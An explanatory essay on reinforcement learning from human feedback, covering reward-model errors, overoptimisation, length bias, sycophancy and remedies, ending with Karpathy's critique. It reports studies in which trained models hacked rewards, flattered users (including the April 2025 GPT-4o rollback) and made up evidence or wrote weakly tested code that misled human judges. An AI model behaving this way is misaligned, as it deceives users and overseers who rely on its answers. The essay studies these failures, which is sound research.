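Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning used less than 2 per cent as much computing as GPT-3's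 pretraining. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT by about the same margin, so it had not just learned the tastes of particular labellers.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's version, which skipped the human-written answers. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model that offered two replies at every turn. In one task they chose the more helpful reply. In another they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, which counted as the worse one in training. They made about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons, and some 20 people supplied about 80 per cent of the data. In the final phase Anthropic retrained the reward model and the policy roughly every week on fresh conversations, much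 as the Atari researchers had kept labelling new clips. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, although Bai and colleagues warn that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

### The training objective and its optimum

The policy in these studies does not simply maximise the reward model's score. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, p(y) the probability that the trained policy gives it, and r(y) the reward model's score. The reward used in training is

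R(y) = r(y) − β · log [ p(y) / p₀(y) ]

The second term charges the policy for making an answer more likely than it was at the start. Averaged over the policy's answers, this becomes

J(p) = E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. InstructGPT's objective also included a term for predicting ordinary pretraining text, which limited the loss of other skills.

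The KL penalty keeps the policy's text readable and close to the kind on which the reward model was trained. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it in a test with the review classifier as the reward, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" In another run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still favoured natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

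The policy that maximises J has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues state in their paper. Define

p\*(y) = p₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ p₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log [ p\*(y) / p₀(y) ] + β · log Z

Putting this into J cancels p₀ and leaves

J(p) = β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first part does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the best possible policy. p\* is the starting policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

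Suppose the starting model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the reward model likes the rarest one most:

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

With β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, or 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z = 2.15, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06. With β = 0.1, the policy almost always gives answer C.

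An answer with zero probability under the starting model would still have zero probability at any β, so the optimum only reweights answers the starting model could already write. A small β also magnifies the effect of errors in the reward. If the reward model overrates an answer by e, the optimum multiplies that answer's odds by exp(e/β). Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05. At that value, an error of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7, and an error of 1 multiplies them by almost 500 million.

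In practice, developers stop training well before that. In the test with the review classifier, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their policies and the optimum after two million practice answers, though longer training largely closed it. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set β at 0.001, so low that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. With β that low, the length of training is mainly what limits the policy.

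### How often people agree

Anyone who counts a finished Go board correctly finds the same winner. Human judgements of text agree less often, and the four language studies measured how much less. The last column shows how often the reward model chose the same answer as a labeller.

| Study | Two labellers agree | Labeller and researcher agree | Reward model and labeller agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerfulness, best of four | 38% | 44% | – |
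| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries, best of four | 46% | 38% | – |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 72% | 77% | 70% on the imitating model's summaries, 62% on the RLHF model's |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 73% | – | 72% for familiar labellers, 70% for new ones |
| Bai and colleagues | – | 63% | 74%, 70% and 67% on successively better answers |

Random guessing would produce 25 per cent agreement in the 2019 study, where labellers chose one answer out of four, and 50 per cent in the others. The body of the 2019 paper gives 38 and 46 per cent as the agreement between the researchers and the labellers, but its table gives them as the agreement between pairs of labellers. Researchers also often disagreed with one another. In the 2019 study, two researchers picked the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, much more often than two labellers did. In the 2020 study, researchers agreed with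 each other on 73 per cent of pairs, slightly less than the 77 per cent on which they agreed with their labellers.

A reward model that matches 72 per cent of human choices sounds poor, but the labels themselves are unreliable. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that all pairs are equally hard, and that two raters err independently. If each picks the better answer with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

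q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, so q = ½ · (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) ≈ 0.84

Each labeller is right about 84 per cent of the time, so a perfect judge of quality would match a single labeller's choices only that often. On the same assumptions, InstructGPT's reward model, which matched about 72 per cent of labels, would pick the better answer about 83 per cent of the time (0.83 × 0.84 + 0.17 × 0.16 ≈ 0.72), making it about as good as one labeller.

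Some pairs are harder to judge than others, however, which changes the ceiling. Suppose instead that raters always agree on 46 per cent of pairs and choose at random on the other 54 per cent. They again agree 73 per cent of the time, because 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73, but a perfect judge would match only 73 per cent of labels. A reward model with 72 per cent accuracy could therefore be 1 point or 12 points below the ceiling, depending on how difficulty varies across pairs.

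Voting is a rough way to tell these cases apart. If the disagreements are coin tosses, a majority of three labellers predicts a researcher's choice no better than one labeller does. If all pairs are equally hard, a vote should raise agreement from 72 to about 78 per cent. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common choice of three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent. Much of the noise on those summaries therefore seems to have been error that averaging can remove. The calculation assumes that labellers and researchers make mistakes independently, which is not always true.

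### Four sources of error

Some errors are random slips, such as misreading an answer or clicking on the wrong one. The next labeller probably won't repeat the same slip, so more labels help. These labels can be on different pairs, because the reward model averages over many similar pairs. In their summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, and leaving out labellers with poor agreement rates did not improve the reward model. Including low-confidence labels also worked better than omitting them. In Anthropic's data, the largest reward model agreed with researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if training had averaged out some of the crowdworkers' slips. But doubling the number of comparisons in the summarisation study raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

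People also disagree for good reasons. One Reddit post in the summarisation study came from a bride-to-be anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary covered most of her worries but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one. Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of this split but wouldn't remove it.

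The reward model has to represent such a split as a single difference in score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote of four to three gives a difference of log(4/3), or 0.29. If the starting model is equally likely to write either summary, the optimal policy at β = 1 writes the minority's choice three times in seven. At β = 0.05, the odds in favour of the majority's choice become (4/3)²⁰, about 315 to 1. Training that came anywhere near this optimum would make the model almost always write the summary that only a narrow majority of labellers preferred.

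It therefore matters who the labellers are. InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, following OpenAI's instructions. Most comparisons had only one label, so Ouyang and colleagues often could not tell a real disagreement from a mistake. They also note that the average preference may be the wrong target when, for example, a text disproportionately affects a minority group. The criteria for judging responses can also conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on a mixture of both datasets worked, but required someone to choose the proportions.

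Errors that labellers share are harder to find, because they do not show up in agreement figures. In the 2019 summarisation task, the model learned to copy. Its summaries consisted of whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Labellers preferred them to human-written summaries for 96 per cent of the posts and 84 per cent of the articles, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even better than the model's summaries. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers had asked labellers only to ensure accuracy. Copying did help with accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate. But Ziegler and colleagues concluded that some labellers were checking mainly for copying, because it was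 quick, and that this was not the quality the researchers had wanted the model to learn.

Similar cases turned up later. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have checked by clicking. When someone asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told labellers to reward modesty about what one knows.

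Suppose that both raters in the earlier calculation follow the same mistaken rule on a tenth of the pairs, and so choose the worse answer on those pairs 84 per cent of the time. They still agree on 73 per cent of all pairs, but each now picks the better answer on only 77 per cent, down from 84. More labels from the same people, with the same instructions, would train the reward model to follow the mistaken rule more closely.

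Better instructions can fix some problems that collecting more labels can't. For the 2020 study, OpenAI trained its labellers more closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and had them write down what they took a summary to mean before they saw the post. When researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95 per cent. Discussion presumably corrects slips and settles the criteria, but it could also spread one person's mistake to everyone.

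The reward model adds errors of its own, especially on unfamiliar text. The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* helps explain why. The network turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, or features (4,096 in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model), and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them. If only that layer is trained, fitting it to comparisons is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The data cannot determine the weight of a feature that never differs within a training pair, or separate the effects of features that always differ together. In one pair from the review, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that its information may be out of date. The person preferred the second answer, but the label does not record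 whether this was because it was right, longer or more cautious.

Anthropic's researchers found an error of this kind with a question about how US presidential elections work. They wrote two replies themselves, one that admitted not knowing and suggested a web search, and another that was confident and well organised but wrong. The wrong reply said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270). The reward models scored it much higher than the other reply. They had been trained only on text from language models, so their training data contained no polished, deliberately misleading answers by humans. In the summarisation study, researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers were not asking for advice. The smaller reward model scored the spoiled version higher about two-thirds of the time,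 perhaps because nearly two-thirds of the posts in its dataset were about relationships, where people often ask for advice. The larger reward model made this mistake only a quarter of the time.

More labels reduce these errors if they cover the text on which the reward model fails. Bai and colleagues tested this with two helpfulness datasets of equal size. One had about 44,000 comparisons of the earliest model's replies, and the other had about 15,000 from each of three stages of training. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second dataset.

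As the policy improves, human judgement gets less reliable too. Two labellers comparing summaries from the imitating model agreed 71 per cent of the time, and the reward model agreed with a labeller 70 per cent of the time. For summaries from the RLHF model, the figures were 60 and 62 per cent, although the labellers' figure has a standard error of six points. Good answers resemble each other more closely, so mistakes and differences of taste decide more of the comparisons, whereas Go games are no harder to score when the players are stronger.

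### What accuracy on held-out pairs leaves out

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out of training. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but the optimal policy depends on exp(r/β), so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter too.

If the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in the example are the real quality of answers A, B and C, then a reward model that scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02 orders every pair correctly. But at β = 1 the optimum hardly moves, and average quality stays at 0.50. A reward model that scores them 0, 2 and 1 gets one of the three pairs wrong, yet its optimum raises average quality to 0.89. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a 2025 paper, Noam Razin and colleagues proved more generally that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy tends to produce, the policy learns very slowly, however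 accurate the reward model is. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can do better.

The formula for the optimum gives a sense of why the spread matters. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores over the starting model's answers. As long as the policy has not moved far, multiplying by exp(r/β) raises the average score by about σ²/β, at a KL divergence of about σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

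gain in average score ≈ σ · √(2 · KL)

For the same movement away from the starting model, doubling the spread of scores doubles the gain in score. Bai and colleagues found that the gain grew roughly with the square root of that movement for much of their training. Multiplying every score by 100 would fix the toy example, but it would not fix a reward model that separates answers in general while giving similar scores to the ones a particular policy writes. Razin and colleagues showed that the same reward model can work well for training one language model and poorly for training another, a difference that no single accuracy figure can capture.

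*RewardBench 2*, which Saumya Malik and colleagues released in 2025, mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. Their scores predicted performance well in best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks the best of several finished answers. The scores were less reliable for PPO training, where a high-scoring reward model could still give poor results if it came from a different model family than the policy.

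Held-out pairs also come from a fixed set of answers, while training changes which answers are common. Suppose the starting model in the example also writes a fourth, worthless answer once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10. The answer would appear in about one test pair in 500, so the error would lower measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But at β = 1 the answer's weight is 0.001 × e¹⁰, or 22, against 2.15 for the other three together, so the optimal policy would write it 91 per cent of the time.

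## Training too hard against a reward model, 2022–2025

Answers that the reward model scores too highly do little harm while they are rare, but training makes them common. Past some point the harm outweighs the gains, and answers get worse while the reward model's scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Stiennon and colleagues observed it in 2020 with summaries of Reddit posts, which labellers liked less once training against the reward model had gone far enough. To find the point where quality starts to fall, a developer needs new human judgements at every stage of training, which is expensive.

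### A network in place of the labellers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by using a reward model in place of people. They took InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as an answer's real quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one, so the labels had none of the noise of human ones. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy and used the gold model only to measure the results, much as the Atari researchers had used the hidden game score.

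They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling. With n answers to choose from, its KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the team fitted the gold score R with

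best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The fitted values of a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves and b how fast the improvement wears off. R starts at zero and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when tested up to n = 60,000. The second formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

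Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak comes at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). The whole gain is gone at d = a/b, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b · log d, which puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a height of b · d. The gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, values picked for easy arithmetic, best-of-n gives:

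| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The first ten samples bring most of the gain, and the decline after the peak is slow.

The paper includes the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten samples, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Out of 100 samples, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado being a swirling cloud. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Out of 30,000 samples, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it higher than the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in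 averages over many questions.

### What moved the peak

Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for every size of reward model, while b fell steadily as the reward model grew. A modest gain in robustness has a large effect. If a stays at 0.8, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 5.3 and raises its height from 1.1 to 1.6.

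More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not.

Increasing the policy's size did not make it exploit the proxy faster. A policy with six billion parameters started from better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from the training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The team tried only these two sizes, and they did not think either policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

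Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner at a point on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

These curves also depend on the gold model, which is itself a network trained on human comparisons. The experiment could measure how far the proxies diverged from the gold model, but not how far the gold model diverges from human judgement. If a policy found answers that both networks overrate, the gold score would still rise. Both networks are built like GPT-3, which makes shared errors more likely, so human judges might well notice quality falling before the gold score drops.

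### Why noise alone cannot turn the curve

It may seem obvious that a noisy reward leads to bad answers when a policy trains on it for too long, but ordinary noise doesn't have this effect. Suppose that the proxy score is the sum of an answer's real quality and an error, that the two are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Take the answers that score 3 units above average. Quality and error are interchangeable in this set-up, so on average each must contribute half, and the answers are 1.5 units better than average. Answers that score 6 are 3 units better. In general the share of a high score that reflects real quality is

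Var(quality) / [ Var(quality) + Var(error) ]

If the errors had twice the variance of quality, only a third of the gain in proxy score would be a gain in quality, but quality would keep rising with more optimisation. The gold scores fell, so Gao and colleagues concluded that something other than this kind of noise was involved.

One candidate is a different kind of error, one with a heavy-tailed distribution. Extreme values in such a distribution thin out more slowly than any exponential curve, as the sizes of financial gains and losses do. When the sum of quality and heavy-tailed error is very large, the error is probably huge and the quality average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty cannot guard against such errors.

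A small calculation illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 1 in average reward at a KL divergence of only 0.013. If it instead produces errors above a million once in a million answers, the gain is the same and the divergence falls below 0.00003. Real quality doesn't change in either case. With a thinner tail, where the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), the first change would require a divergence of about 1, and producing larger errors less often would not reduce it.

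Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of error real reward models make. The scores of tens of thousands of random texts and model-written answers looked mostly light-tailed, though one of the plots was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings of tokens that the larger model would overrate. If a policy used the best string they found 1 per cent of the time, its KL divergence would be 13.35 and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to explain the downturn, although a more thorough search might find strings that the model overrates more, and OpenAI's reward models could be different.

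Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality would only bring quality back to where it started. Quality falls below that level only if the answers the proxy overrates are also worse than average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the earlier result.

### Three answers and one bad habit

A toy example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), shows how such a dependence produces the whole curve. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the first two 49 per cent of the time each and the third 2 per cent of the time. People would find the answers acceptable with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The reward model mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third answer, and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

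At the start this looks like a good reward model. If two answers to the prompt differ, it ranks them correctly 92 per cent of the time. Gans works out the starting point and the end point of training. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum, with β as the price of moving away from the starting model, fills in the rest:

| β | Share of the third answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
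| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.614 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Early in training, the policy moves from the second answer to the first, and acceptability rises. Later it moves from the first to the third, which the reward model scores only 0.02 higher. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer would see no sign of a problem in the training record.

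Gao and colleagues likewise attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if the longer answer is always the better one in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. That rule will fail once the policy writes answers longer than any in the data. The frozen reward models in the Atari experiments failed on unfamiliar play in the same way.

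### Length

Answers have grown longer in actual training runs. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: people's comparisons of answers to general questions (the WebGPT data), votes on a technical forum, and preferences from a language model. On the WebGPT questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

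To isolate the effect of length, the team grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so 98 per cent of the improvement came from longer answers. Length accounted for about 73 per cent of the improvement on the machine-labelled conversations and 47 per cent on the forum questions, where answers were already near the length limit.

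They then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, this model beat the starting model in 56 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent for the model trained with the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers. That bias can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than the length reward did but won only 48 per cent of the time. The team suspects that the KL penalty used in training kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it added more description to reach the target.

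The reward model seems to have learned little beyond a preference for longer answers. The people who supplied the comparisons may have had good reason to prefer them, since a longer answer can be more informative. But when the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely above chance. Tripling the KL penalty brought the average answer down to 120 tokens, but the resulting model won only 45 per cent of comparisons with the standard one.

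### Agreement with the user

Reward models can also favour sycophantic answers, which tell users what they already believe. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of this behaviour in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which reply people chose. The regression predicted the choice correctly for 71.3 per cent of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, each feature on its own changed the probability of a reply being chosen by only up to about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

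The team also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45 per cent of the time. The test was severe because each false reply was the one that another reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

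It is less clear whether training against such a reward model makes an assistant more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's stated taste and to repeat the user's mistakes. But best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made it less common for responses to repeat the user's mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so imitation must have contributed.

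*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded replies in three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. It seems that people's choices create some pressure to agree with users, but that much of it is pressure to agree when the user is right.

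### Wrong answers that convince people

Besides exploiting a reward model's errors, a policy can learn to mislead the people who judge its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long passages for which the model had to choose one of two answers and argue for it. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model separately against two reward models. One had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of answers, and the other from human judgements of arguments like those in the test. Then 35 people recruited online had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct.

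With the Chatbot Arena reward, people approved 9.4 percentage points more of the model's answers after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted the wrong answer 46.7 per cent of the time before and 70.2 per cent after. With the other reward model, this acceptance rate rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, but afterwards it argued consistently and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics.

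A second experiment, on programming problems, had no learned reward model because there were too few human judgements to train one. The researchers had noticed that people check programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests available. After this training, students accepted 47.9 per cent of the model's wrong programs, up from 29.6 per cent, even though they had ten minutes for each, could run the code, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test a student wrote.

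The models were small and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. But the result matters for any plan to fix a reward model by collecting more comparisons, because those comparisons would come from the people the policy has learned to mislead.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The same problem can occur in a deployed product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained what had happened and acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

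The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company did not publish a measurement of how much the ratings contributed, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

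Before the release, offline evaluations looked good, and a small number of users in trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The trials could not easily have caught the problem, because they too measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy evaluations and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

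### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a quarter of the comparisons mislabelled. Using the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling and improved the final gold score by up to 70 per cent. In reinforcement learning, either method reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

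An ensemble of reward models helps only where its members make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of separately pretrained models protected better against reward hacking than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Policies could still exploit errors shared by every member.

Fresh labels on the policy's latest answers attack the problem more directly. They had stopped reward hacking in the Atari games, and they produced a better assistant at Anthropic. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round contributes (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)), and the total is

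R(d) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The gain over a single round is b · d · log k. With b = 0.4, d = 2.7 and four rounds, that is about 1.5 standard deviations. This result is derived, not measured, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add together. The formula also implies that k rounds make the peak k times as high, so it must fail beyond some number of rounds, as the paper notes. New labels do nothing about ordinary noise.

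The remaining remedies change how the policy trains and leave the reward model as it is. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that exploits tend to be found at sharp peaks of the reward, where a slight change in the answer makes the score drop sharply. Real quality seldom changes so abruptly. Their method therefore subtracts a multiple of the policy gradient's squared length from the reward. This penalty is large where the reward is steep, so it steers the policy towards broad, flat peaks without holding it near the starting model. To calculate the correction, the program moves the weights a tiny step along the gradient, computes the gradient again and compares the two.

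They also tested a gentler form of KL penalty that measures distance from a recent copy of the policy and replaces the copy at regular intervals. On Reddit summaries, with an eight-billion-parameter gold model as judge, these resets raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. For the strongest model they tried they made no difference. The next table gives win rates against reference answers on general instructions, after the team had tuned each method and stopped each run early:

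| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No safeguard | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Here the KL penalty did better than early stopping alone, unlike in the 2022 experiment, which supports the earlier warning about training settings. Gradient regularisation did best at every size, and its advantage was greatest when the reward model was weak. But the models were small, and the same language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the table measures how well each policy matched that model's preferences and can't show whether people would agree. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the method could lead a policy towards a reward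 that is flat and wrong. A reward model's bias towards long answers may well be such an error, since adding a sentence changes the score only a little.

None of these training methods can remove a preference that the labellers hold. Wen and colleagues instead rewarded their models for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and the answers that were still wrong misled people far less often.

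## The argument that RLHF is barely reinforcement learning, August 2024

Measurements of overoptimisation were almost two years old when Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI earlier in 2024, turned the problem into a comparison with AlphaGo. Karpathy's post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, is short and informal, but its argument breaks down into steps:

1. DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win games, and the program eventually surpassed the best human players.
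2. Suppose DeepMind had used RLHF instead. It would have shown people pairs of board positions, asked which they liked better, collected perhaps 100,000 answers and trained a reward model to predict them. The policy would then have learned to reach positions that the reward model scores highly.
3. Whether people like a position can be a misleading guide to whether it wins the game.
4. A worse problem is that the policy would quickly find positions unlike any in the comparisons, which are bad but happen to get very high scores.
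5. Language models face both problems. A reward model for text predicts what raters like, which is different from solving the user's problem, and a policy that trains against it for too long starts giving answers such as "The the the the the the".
6. Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but the policy then finds others. They therefore have to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

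Karpathy still called RLHF a net benefit. The Decoder's headline, *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM*, was harsher than his post justified.

The title combines three independent claims: that RLHF is not reinforcement learning by definition, that its reward measures the wrong thing, and that its reward breaks down under long training. Karpathy argues mainly for the last two, and he describes the final stage of the imagined AlphaGo as running "RL with respect to" the reward model.

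### How far the Go example goes

The Atari experiments by DeepMind and OpenAI were close to this thought experiment. Learned rewards produced superhuman play in some games and failures in others, so the dangers in steps 3 and 4 are real, but their severity varies by game.

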